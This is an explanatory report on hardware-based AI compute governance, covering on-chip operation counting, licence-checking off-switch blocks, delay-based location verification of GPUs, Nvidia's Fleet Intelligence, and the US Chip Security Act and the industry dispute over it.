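Separate log entries for each accelerator prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log would list 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

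Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log for 10,000 accelerators would need about 280 kilobytes, and one for a million roughly 30 megabytes. In the 30-day example, a finished model would come with a signed log of 10,000 entries that added up to about 10²⁵. A developer that had claimed to use only 20% of its chips for training would have to explain the rest. To protect commercial secrets, the system could release only a statement that the total was below a certain limit.

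A developer might try to hide earlier training by saving a partly trained model and bringing it back as ordinary data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor could hash all incoming data and require an auditor to confirm where it came from. Or it could accept only data whose hash someone had recorded months earlier. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month wait between runs, a developer would need more than two years to reach 10²⁷ in stages.

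All of this arithmetic assumes that each processor has a measure of how much work its own accelerator has done. Petrie and Aarne suggest measuring this from performance counters, the code sent to the accelerator or power use, so the guarantee processor could still depend on the debugging counters that Ansari distrusts. It could check the accelerator's work independently by repeating a random sample of the calculations. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell GPU, enough to check one of the GPU's 192 main computing units. Repeating calculations would catch false results, but operations that the developer never declared might have to be found in other ways, such as from unexplained power use.

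#### Signing, updates and the enclosure

The guarantee processor would sign its reports with its own private key. Petrie and Aarne propose joint approval for updates, under which the processor could require more signatures to replace all its firmware than to make a small change to one setting. Ansari says the designers recommend open designs such as OpenTitan or Caliptra for this processor. Both already have documented debug locks. The guarantee processor would also need its own debug port closed, because its owner might otherwise be able to reach the signing key through it.

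The enclosure is less familiar in AI hardware. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, IBM and Private Machines sold four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, although an older IBM device had been broken. But these are cryptographic processors, which produce much less heat than an AI accelerator. Petrie and colleagues calculate in their 2024 interim report that a 700-watt GPU cooled through a copper wall two centimetres thick would run about 42°C hotter than the outside of the wall. Some newer GPUs produce 1,200 watts, which would raise the difference to about 73°C if the chip were the same size.

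Designers could ease the problem by sealing a whole server or rack, with room inside for a cooling system. However, a larger enclosure contains more parts that can fail, and technicians would have to open it to repair them. An attacker who got into it would also reach many accelerators at once.

Petrie and Aarne divide the remaining work into four projects: the enclosure, the processor, a method for describing and checking computations, and software that decides whether a workload complies with a rule. Their estimates add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of fitting the system to real accelerators, and they suggest a budget of $10 million to $100 million. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much performance a chip would lose if all its data passed through another processor. Petrie and Aarne estimate one part of that loss. Encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic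 would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, more than the 1 to 2% they consider a significant burden in ordinary circumstances. Dedicated encryption circuits might reduce this.

### Thousands of licence-checking blocks

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading control across thousands of "security blocks" on the chip, rather than relying on a single enclosure or processor. Each block controls a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as sending data in one of two directions. The block generates a random number, and an outside authoriser signs a licence for that number. After checking the signature, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance. It subtracts one for each operation it permits, and permits no more when the allowance reaches zero. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

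The blocks would take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion:

10,000 × 40,000 = 4 × 10⁸ transistors

4 × 10⁸ ÷ 8 × 10¹⁰ = 0.005, or 0.5% of the chip

This assumes that a share of the transistors takes up the same share of the area, which is only approximately true. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough once designers add protection against physical attacks, because this protection takes up considerable space in smartcards and payment terminals. If the protection made each block four times as large, the total would rise to 2%. That could still be acceptable, so area is unlikely to decide whether makers adopt the design.

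The blocks count operations but don't report them. The authoriser signs the licences, but the chip produces no signed output. A regulator would know how much use it had licensed, and therefore the most that each chip could have done, but not how much the chip had actually done or for which model. The paper suggests that future blocks could produce a signed log of the computations they had allowed, which would bring the design much closer to a meter.

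The authoriser could change its conditions for granting licences at any time, but the blocks would be fixed in hardware. Their public keys are part of the circuit, so an owner can't replace them, but a maker can't repair them either. The paper therefore proposes mixing several kinds of block in each chip, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none. One variant records every licence in antifuses, which a chip can set only once. Daily licences over five years would use about 2,000 of them.

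Makers would have to fit the blocks into a working accelerator and show that the blocks don't stop it by mistake. They would also need a way to collect the random numbers. If each of 10,000 blocks produced a 128-bit number, every licence request would send 160 kilobytes out of the chip. That is little data, but the operator of an isolated data centre might worry that the chip could hide other information in it.

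### Reporting and disabling need different hardware

A reporting system can tolerate some attacks as long as they leave evidence, so Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verification. An enforcement system needs a self-disabling enclosure, with sensors, a battery to power them and a means of destroying the chip.

Reporting and enforcement systems would also handle updates differently. Under a reporting system, chip owners could choose when to install new rules, because each signed report would show which version the chip was using. An enforcement system would have to force the update, perhaps by requiring licences that work only with recent firmware. With three-month licences, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce this delay but create more work for operators and increase the risk of an accidental shutdown.

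Petrie and Aarne also consider protecting owners from excessive restrictions by letting them always return to a minimal set of rules. But if someone found a security flaw in those rules, the regulator couldn't fix it without the owners' cooperation. A reporting system wouldn't need this protection, because its rules couldn't stop the chip.

### Readiness, prototypes and development time

Ansari rates 20 governance mechanisms on a four-point scale. The ratings for those closest to the designs above are mostly low:

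| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Deployable now |
| Power monitoring, for rough detection | Deployable now |
| Attestation with existing commercial hardware | Near-term |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research |
| Proof of training, including Shavit's scheme | Needs research |
| Verifiable claims from a guarantee processor | Needs research |
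| Off-switches built into the chip | Needs research |
| Joint cryptographic approval of training runs | Speculative |

"Needs research" means a mechanism is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. Ansari worked from published literature and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed, so the table may omit progress inside chip companies.

Parts of these systems are further along than the ratings suggest. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues described work on a proof of concept that used ordinary components and open hardware and software, cost less than $5,000 a unit, and wasn't intended to meet all their security requirements. By April 2025, a FlexHEG prototype had taken high-resolution power measurements, and two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, were developing signed records of how a developer had trained a model. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the CPU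 and GPU help sign a record of the software and data loaded for training. An auditor who received the detailed logs could check them against the signatures. This could provide evidence about the work a developer declares, but the developer could still run other software without producing a record.

CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading chip companies could develop adequate security in 18 months to four years. Ansari cites a further four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Petrie and Aarne give a similar estimate for monitoring hardware built into accelerators. They estimate that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace older ones in advanced AI development, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work. If work started in December 2026, the replacement would be complete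 between 2030 and 2034.

Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027. Even on their shortest estimate, built-in hardware would have arrived around the start of 2029, so only firmware or equipment added to existing servers could have met the 2027 goal. They thought such an add-on might take two to four years if it was easy to integrate.

Governments that need to act quickly might use measures outside the chip. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* judges that governments could securely remove the fast connections between chips, or limit them to 100 kilobits per second, with a year's notice. It is less confident about wiping memory to remove partly trained models, since this might require erasing more than 99.99% of the memory in a server rack. These measures could serve as a stopgap, but they restrict training without measuring it, so a regulator couldn't use them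 to find out how much computation had gone into a model.

Development times also depend on whether chip makers want the function. JTAG spread because it saved manufacturers money, and supporters of on-chip monitoring have looked for a similar incentive. In December 2024, CNAS proposed exempting chips with approved security and governance features from new export restrictions. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip companies might use monitoring to enforce their own terms of sale, for example against customers who buy gaming GPUs in bulk to train AI. That would help chip makers but give buyers a new reason to resist monitoring.

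### What the designs take from debug practice

| Design | Borrowed | New |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit's snapshots | Copying a chip's memory for later study | Hashes that commit a developer to one account of its training |
| Performance counters | The counters and the signed-report system | A signed total that the owner can't reset |
| Guarantee processor | Counters, trace, memory access and signed updates | Counts combined across chips, and an enclosure for a very hot processor |
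| Licence-checking blocks | Random challenges, signed responses and fuses | Thousands of separate checks on which the chip's operation depends |

The parts borrowed from debug interfaces are mostly sensors and locks, which chipmakers already know how to build and operate. Most of the new parts address problems that an engineer using a debug tool doesn't normally face: an owner who wants to cheat, or the need to treat thousands of chips as one machine.

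The licence-checking blocks look the most like a debug lock. As in Arm's signed unlock, the chip issues a challenge and uses a public key to check the response. But the chip stops working without a licence, whereas it doesn't need a debug token for normal operation. If a maker's token server fails for a week, some engineers have to wait to diagnose faulty chips, but if a licence server fails for longer than its licences last, every accelerator that depends on it shuts down. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests licences that last for days, with emergency delivery by satellite or on storage devices carried to the data centre. Issuing debug tokens gives makers little practice in running a service that must always renew licences before they expire.

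## Location checks on AI chips in trials and in legislation

A location check requires much less of a chip than a compute meter or an operating licence does. The chip has to prove its identity and answer quickly over a network, and Nvidia's recent GPUs already contain a private key for signing such answers. Governments are therefore closer to requiring location reporting than any other kind of chip reporting. Two measures would check location without depending on a debug port. Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that some foreign cloud companies would have to verify where their GPUs are, and Congress is considering a bill that would require location checks on advanced chips sent abroad.

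Smuggling is the reason for both the trials and the legislation. The US has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 there in 2024 and 2025. The number is uncertain because researchers have to extrapolate from the schemes that investigators have uncovered. A chip may pass through server makers, distributors and resellers before it reaches its user, and it can be diverted at any sale. *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) reports that US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments. These devices work without any support from the chip, but they help only with shipments that officials already suspect.

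### How delay limits distance

In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed locating chips by timing their replies to a signal. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes this method as harder to fake than satellite positioning, though much less precise. Satellite signals also often fail to get through a data centre's walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out. In outline, a delay-based check works like this:

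1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the timer when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
4. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The number has to be unpredictable because otherwise a computer near the landmark could store signed replies in advance. The conversion relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km per second. Suppose that a reply takes 10 milliseconds in total, and so at most 5 milliseconds on average in each direction:

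0.005 seconds × 300,000 km per second = 1,500 km

In optical fibre, light travels at only about 200,000 km per second, so a chip connected by fibre would be within about 1,000 km.

If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, even the looser limit is enough to show that the chip is not in China. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km away, and the mainland is farther. A regulator doesn't have to trust the owner's network or know the route the signal took.

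A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location. If the same chip took 40 milliseconds to answer, it could be anywhere within 6,000 km of the landmark, an area that includes all of Malaysia and practically all of China. It could be in Shanghai, or next door to the landmark on a congested connection. Measuring delay is therefore a good way to confirm that a chip is near a landmark but a poor way to show that it is far away.

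This asymmetry makes the method hard to cheat. An owner can easily delay a reply, but that only widens the area where the chip might be. Routing traffic through a server in an approved country doesn't help either, since the signal still has to travel to the chip and back. However, a smuggler and an honest operator with a poor connection can produce the same result, so a failed check can only justify an investigation.

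### From one limit to a location

The speed of light gives only a loose upper limit on a chip's distance, because real cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delay. A regulator would usually want a closer estimate. A later design note, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, explains how landmarks could allow for these delays. The landmarks first measure the delays between one another, over distances that are already known. A curve drawn from these measurements then gives a maximum distance for each delay, set so that about 95% of the known distances fall below it.

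When checking a chip, each landmark takes about 20 measurements and keeps the shortest, the one least affected by congestion. The chip should be in the area where the landmarks' distance limits overlap. The note cites research that achieved accuracy within 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks, and similar precision in the United States using 450. That is accurate enough to confirm that a chip is in Malaysia. Confirming that a chip is in Taiwan is harder because China is less than 200 km away. The note therefore recommends more landmarks near such borders, possibly with secure satellite positioning.

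The closer estimate is also less secure. No signal can travel faster than light, but an owner with a faster connection than the ones used for calibration could make the chip appear nearer than it is. The design note describes this as possible but expensive, and suggests comparing the result with other information about the network.

Occasional errors matter when the number of chips is large. Suppose that a regulator checks one million chips a day and that 0.1% of honest chips fail each check. That would produce 1,000 false leads a day. If the failures were independent and the regulator acted only after three in a row, it could expect one false lead every 1,000 days:

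1,000,000 × 0.001³ = 0.001 per day

In practice the failures would be correlated, because one damaged undersea cable could delay every reply from a data centre for a week. The regulator would therefore also need to know about network faults. The note recommends comparing measurements over hours or days before flagging a chip.

All these calculations locate the private key, which shows where the chip is only if the key is still inside it. The GPU doesn't usually handle the network connection, so the server's CPU would relay its messages. The designers would have to ensure that the CPU could not copy the key or sign replies on its own. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, warns that someone with physical access to the GPU might also extract the key. It proposes identifying a GPU by the small physical differences between chips, and the prototype recognised the right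 GPU in up to 100% of small-scale tests. A working system would have to recognise the right one among hundreds of thousands of nearly identical chips.

### Demonstrations and early cost estimates

Developers have demonstrated delay-based location checks on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. They used servers from Google's Cloud Run service as landmarks, which suggests that a regulator could rent much of the system from existing companies. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, also cites H100 demonstrations and says the method can identify a chip's country without changing the hardware.

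Neither account gives the number of chips, the error rate or the result of any attempt to cheat. The demonstrations are good evidence that a GPU already on sale can take part in a location check, but they are not evidence that the check would work against an owner trying to defeat it, which is the harder requirement.

Most of the remaining work would be in firmware and on the network. Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update, according to AI Frontiers. James Petrie, one of the FlexHEG designers and a former firmware engineer at Intel, told the site that this wouldn't be much work. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that Nvidia could do it in as little as six months.

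Published cost estimates are low but inconsistent. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. But Transformer also reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Renting existing servers, as in the demonstration, might explain part of the difference. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 420 accelerators at $30,000 each, so landmarks are unlikely to be the main obstacle. The staff needed to follow up leads may cost more. AI Frontiers describes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, as badly underfunded.

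### The CSET study

The most thorough comparison so far is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable:

| Method | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Yes |
| Sending chips away for inspection | No |
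| Inspection by video | No |
| Inventory software | No |
| Satellite positioning | No |
| Estimating location from network connections | No |
| Timing replies to a signal | Yes |

In an interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise said that none of the rejected methods was secure enough and that some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. An honest company can use inventory software to locate its equipment, just as an honest engineer can use a debug port to see what a chip is doing, but neither tool was designed to work when the owner wants to mislead someone else.

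The researchers then simulated more than 10 million combinations of assumptions about costs and smuggling. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks in these simulations. This is stronger evidence than a single estimate, but it still comes from a model, and its value depends on whether the simulated range included real conditions. No country has run such a system long enough to measure how many smuggled chips it finds.

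CSET prefers a central delay-based system, with physical inspections to investigate the leads it produces. It describes the cost as feasible but "non-trivial", a more cautious judgement than IAPS's. The inspections complement the automatic checks, which can cover a million chips every day but can't show why a reply was slow. An inspector can find out by visiting the data centre.

Repeated checks would also help against a buyer like the one in the Malaysian smuggling case, who moved the chips to China after setting them up for inspectors. The chips would have passed while they were in Malaysia, but they could not have responded quickly enough after the move, and the failed checks would have given investigators a date to start from.

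CSET recommends letting companies choose their own methods at first, while BIS tests the results. BIS could later require the best method or continue to let companies choose. One organisation should be responsible for keeping a record of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. That could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. Without such a record, a check that located a chip in Singapore would not show that its export licence was for Malaysia.

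The researchers also want a third party certified by BIS to run the landmarks and the servers that collect reports, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip company that ran them might have to report one of its own best customers. The maker controls most of the system in both current debug practice and Nvidia's attestation.

CSET expects location checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but concludes that their shortcomings have received too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays CSET's figure for their precision, about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which is too coarse to distinguish neighbouring data centres. A well-resourced opponent might also make a chip appear to be in an approved place.

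A correct location also doesn't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company could rent a GPU in Malaysia over the internet, and the GPU would pass every location check. The Commerce Department announced a separate rule on remote access on 16 November 2026. To enforce it, a regulator would need information about customers, and perhaps workloads, that location checks were designed not to collect.

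### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that companies operating its GPUs can use to monitor chips across several data centres. The data can indicate which country the chips are in. At first its use was voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* later relayed a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners.

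On 30 November 2026, Nvidia went further and said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products for audits by BIS. Nvidia also said it would continue to check equipment at customers' sites after delivery.

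The location function is mainly in software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the operator installs a program that uses server data and communication delays to judge whether the GPUs are where they should be. A GPU's identity, however, depends on a private key in its hardware, and firmware controls the key's use. Nvidia has therefore added a reporting requirement to chips it had already designed, without adding a circuit for this purpose.

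Voltgrid News reports that the attestation Fleet Intelligence relies on is available only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs. The H100 can also sign reports, so the restriction seems to come from the product rather than the older hardware. Smugglers have also traded H100s, which a check limited to newer GPUs would miss.

Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a large trial for on-chip reporting, but smugglers may have taken more than four times as many GPUs to China in two years. The operators of the GPUs in the trial also agreed to use the software. A smuggler can leave it off, and only someone who knows that the GPU exists and should be reporting will find the missing reports suspicious.

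The requirement could close part of this gap, since a neocloud that wants more GPUs would have to account for the ones it has. But Nvidia announced it without giving a starting date, a list of GPU models or a penalty for refusing. Nvidia also has not published the share of attempted diversions that the tool detects. Fleet Intelligence is good evidence that location reporting can run at scale when customers cooperate, but so far it shows little about customers who don't.

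Nvidia is also enforcing the rule as a condition of sale, which gives it influence over companies that want to remain customers but little over a shell company that plans to buy once and disappear.

### The text of the Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version six days later. The 2025 bill applied to high-performance AI chips in two categories of the US export-control list, 3A090 and 4A090 (according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*), and did not target ordinary gaming cards.

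The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible, as far as practicable, to verify reliably whether a chip has been illegally diverted. Chips that stayed in the United States, such as those in a Texas data centre, would not need one.

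The committee defines a mechanism broadly, as software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The listed options include delay-based checks and regular audits at the customer's site. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, says the audits would protect data centres that are deliberately disconnected from the internet. If the bill became law, a company could therefore comply without any new function in a chip.

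Rehman, who is not a lawyer, criticises the audits because the text calls them "periodic" and doesn't require surprise visits. An owner who knows when the inspectors will come can prepare for them, as the Malaysian buyer apparently did. Commerce could avoid the problem by requiring short-notice inspections in its own rules.

Companies would have to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a prohibited destination, or when they had evidence that someone had tampered with the mechanism or tried to deceive it. They would first have a reasonable time to check or repair a faulty mechanism. This wording suits delay-based checks because a missing confirmation is enough to require a report, so a regulator would not have to show from a slow reply that the chip was in China.

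The committee's version also allows much more time than the original bill:

| Step | 2025 bill | March 2026 version | Latest date if enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a first mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Issue the reporting rule | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Require stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

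The first step must use techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect, which favours software checks and inspections over new hardware. The later steps could include functions built into chips. Commerce could also keep a register of the location and user of every exported chip, but the bill doesn't require it to. Whether it does could matter as much as the accuracy of the landmarks, because a chip's location means little without a record of where the chip should be.

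### What the bill would not require

The permitted methods verify whether a chip has been diverted. They don't require the chip to count its operations, identify the model it is training or disclose a customer's data. None of them needs a debug port, so a company could keep every debug function locked while its chips responded to landmark servers over the ordinary network.

The bill also contains a clause about disabling chips, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*. Under this clause, nobody may interpret the law as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here means making a chip stop or slow down outside an approved area. The Center, which supports the bill, says the text explicitly forbids these functions, but the quoted clause would only prevent Commerce from using this law to require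 them. A company could still add a kill switch voluntarily, and Congress could still require one in another law.

The bill therefore requires reporting, but not enforcement in the chip itself. A GPU diverted to China would keep working there at full speed. BIS would learn that it was not at the approved location, and would then have to find the seller, impose penalties or refuse future exports.

### The dispute over feasibility

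In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In 2025, it joined other industry groups in asking Congress for a full review of feasibility and standards before any legislation.

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the House bill, gives a different account of Nvidia's private view. He said in November that company representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could of course implement the measures, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account.

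Foster wants the bill to pass and the association opposed it, so neither is neutral. They may also have been considering different cases. Nvidia could be confident that its GPUs can respond to a landmark, while a smaller chip maker might have no attestation system and an association might worry about a rule that covers every exporter. The technical evidence supports Foster on the narrower point that Nvidia's GPUs can perform the check, because developers have shown it working on H100s and Nvidia is about to require a location tool itself. The evidence also supports the association's word "untested" if it refers to how the system would perform against smugglers.

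Nvidia and other opponents also raise objections about security and foreign customers' trust, which don't depend on whether the checks are feasible.

### Progress in Congress

Supporters have tried to pass the measure as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill that Congress almost always passes. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China. Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators were expected to release a final text in December.

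On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills restricting advanced chip sales to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this a "significant endorsement" of measures that committee members wanted in the defence bill. Three days earlier, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had said the bill should keep advanced American technology from China.

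Scott's committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the same day. Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In 2025, he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. He maintained at the hearing that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) reports the company's position that it had not knowingly sold to firms that diverted its chips.

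The admission weakens one argument against the bill, that it addresses a problem nobody has shown to exist, but it doesn't settle whether location checks are the best response. Scott complained in an opening statement about both smuggling and Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Chip Security Act would help mainly with the smuggling.

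The Act had not become law by the time of the hearing, and its place in the final defence bill was still undecided. Foster plans stricter legislation for 2027 that would require an advanced GPU to have a valid licence before it could connect. That would turn a reporting rule into control over the chip's operation, which the current bill's clause on kill switches was written to avoid.

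## The dispute over security, trust and who holds the keys

Most of the parties arguing over chip monitoring have something at stake. Nvidia sells the chips, advocacy groups campaign over the bill, China is the main target of the export rules, and some of the researchers who assess monitoring designs also develop them. Nvidia's security argument is strong against a remote off-switch but much weaker against a disclosed function that can only report. A foreign buyer who can't inspect the chip may still have good reason to refuse a report-only function, and any choice of who holds the keys would worry someone.

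### Nvidia's case against built-in controls

In August 2025, after lawmakers had proposed location checks, Nvidia argued against building off-switches into GPUs. Its GPUs run in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars as well as data centres. If every GPU had an off-switch, Nvidia argued, an attacker who learned to operate it could shut down all of these. Good security uses several layers so that no single failure brings down the whole system, and an off-switch would add a single point of failure. Nvidia compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

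Nvidia had a commercial reason to reassure its customers. It had recently said that its revenue forecast would have been about $8 billion higher if sales of its H20 chip to China had not stopped. It published the statement in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

The argument about single points of failure is sound, but it also applies to systems Nvidia already runs. Its GPUs accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so one stolen signing key could endanger a whole product line. Nvidia evidently thinks it can manage that risk when the key protects its customers. A function's reliance on a central key is therefore not enough reason to reject it, because the amount of damage someone could do with the key also matters.

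Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a policy group that has long opposed encryption backdoors, both cite Clipper as a warning. But the flaw Blaze found in Clipper is better evidence that a dishonest owner could defeat a mandated function than that the function would endanger an honest owner. The Greek wiretaps more closely match the danger Nvidia describes.

### A disclosed function that can only report

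Nvidia accepts diagnostics and performance monitoring if the user knows about them and consents. Suppose that a law required every exported accelerator to answer location checks, that the maker published the design, and that the function accepted no other commands. Only some of Nvidia's objections would still apply:

| Objection | Would it apply? |
|---|---|
| The function is secret | No |
| Someone could use it to shut down the chip | No, if it has no control over the chip's operation |
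| It is a single point of failure | Partly, because one flaw could expose or falsify many reports |
| The user can't refuse it | Yes |

These answers depend on the function being read-only. A program that only measures delay today could do more after an update, so a law would have to restrict updates as well as the first version.

Consent has been harder to assess since Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence at cloud companies outside the United States. A cloud company that objects can buy its chips elsewhere, but it could also do that under a legal mandate that didn't cover every supplier. Although Fleet Intelligence is software and not a permanent circuit, agreeing to be monitored to obtain scarce chips is very different from asking an engineer to diagnose a faulty one.

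Nvidia has also become more open about the purpose of Fleet Intelligence. It had earlier declined to tell Reuters whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). By December 2026, Huang had told senators that the company deployed the tool to help detect and prevent smuggling, and that no company could stop it alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

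### The reply from the bill's supporters

The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says that location-check software could not disable a chip, slow it down, or detect which model it was training or what data it was processing. The group says the software would run separately from the chip's work, much as temperature monitoring does. It adds that operators already record each GPU's power use, which may reveal more about a company's training schedule than the GPU's location to within 50 miles.

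This description of delay-based checks is fair, and it answers Nvidia's strongest objection. But the Action Fund also reassures customers that the chip's owner would control the software. The same control that protects an honest owner from abuse would let a dishonest owner switch the software off.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law raises a different problem. American and allied organisations use the same chips as everyone else, so attackers who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn the locations of chips in sensitive military or government systems. The Center also warns that attackers might disable the chips, but this warning relies partly on a clause in the 2025 Senate bill that told officials to study ways of modifying diverted chips. Delay-based checks would not need the power to disable chips, though the risk of revealing locations would remain. That risk would matter little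 for a commercial data centre with a public address but could matter a great deal for an ally's secret one.

Hoefer, a government-relations strategist in Washington, argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) that lawful companies would bear most of the cost of location checks while smugglers found ways round them. His proxy server example is weak, because sending a reply through a proxy can't make a distant chip look close to a landmark. His point about false alarms, which honest companies would have to investigate, is stronger. He would rather the government vetted customers, watched resellers more closely and monitored cloud services, though those measures could also work alongside location checks.

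The two sides make opposite predictions about exports. The Action Fund expects reliable checks to let the United States sell more chips to countries where smuggling is a risk, because the alternative is to restrict sales there. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law expects buyers to turn to other suppliers, including Chinese ones. CSIS similarly warns that poorly designed rules could weaken the trust that supports America's lead in chips. None of them offers sales data, and sales could rise in some countries and fall in others.

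### China and the H20

In July 2025, soon after the US government cleared the way for sales of Nvidia's H20 to resume, Chinese regulators summoned the company over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the chip. No law required location checks, but members of Congress had proposed them, and the White House soon confirmed that it was considering chip tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

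China may have questioned the H20's security partly because it wants its companies to buy more domestic chips. But a Chinese regulator without that motive could also have worried about the H20, because American officials were openly discussing tracking and the chip can already sign a report of its own identity. That function is documented and is not a hidden tracker, but it is one of the parts a location check would need.

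The summons's effect on purchases is hard to separate from other causes. US restrictions had already stopped H20 sales, so low sales in that period would not be evidence that Chinese customers distrusted the chip.

Nvidia's denial could not settle the dispute, because buyers have no practical way to check it. Attestation can confirm that a chip has firmware Nvidia approved, but not what that firmware does. Even a buyer with the full source code would need evidence that the circuits matched the published design. Opening a few chips in a laboratory might provide some evidence, but it would destroy those chips and leave the rest unexamined.

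A harmless function can also become harmful later if the maker changes it in an update, perhaps under pressure from its own government. Huang told the Senate that "the U.S. government sets policy" and that Nvidia's responsibility was to comply fully. That gives a buyer in Beijing reason to think that today's assurances would no longer hold if Washington changed its policy.

A foreign buyer also gains little from a function that reports to someone else. But if the function turns out to contain an off-switch, the buyer could lose all its AI computing power during a crisis, when it might need it most. A government could reasonably refuse that risk even if it thought an off-switch was unlikely.

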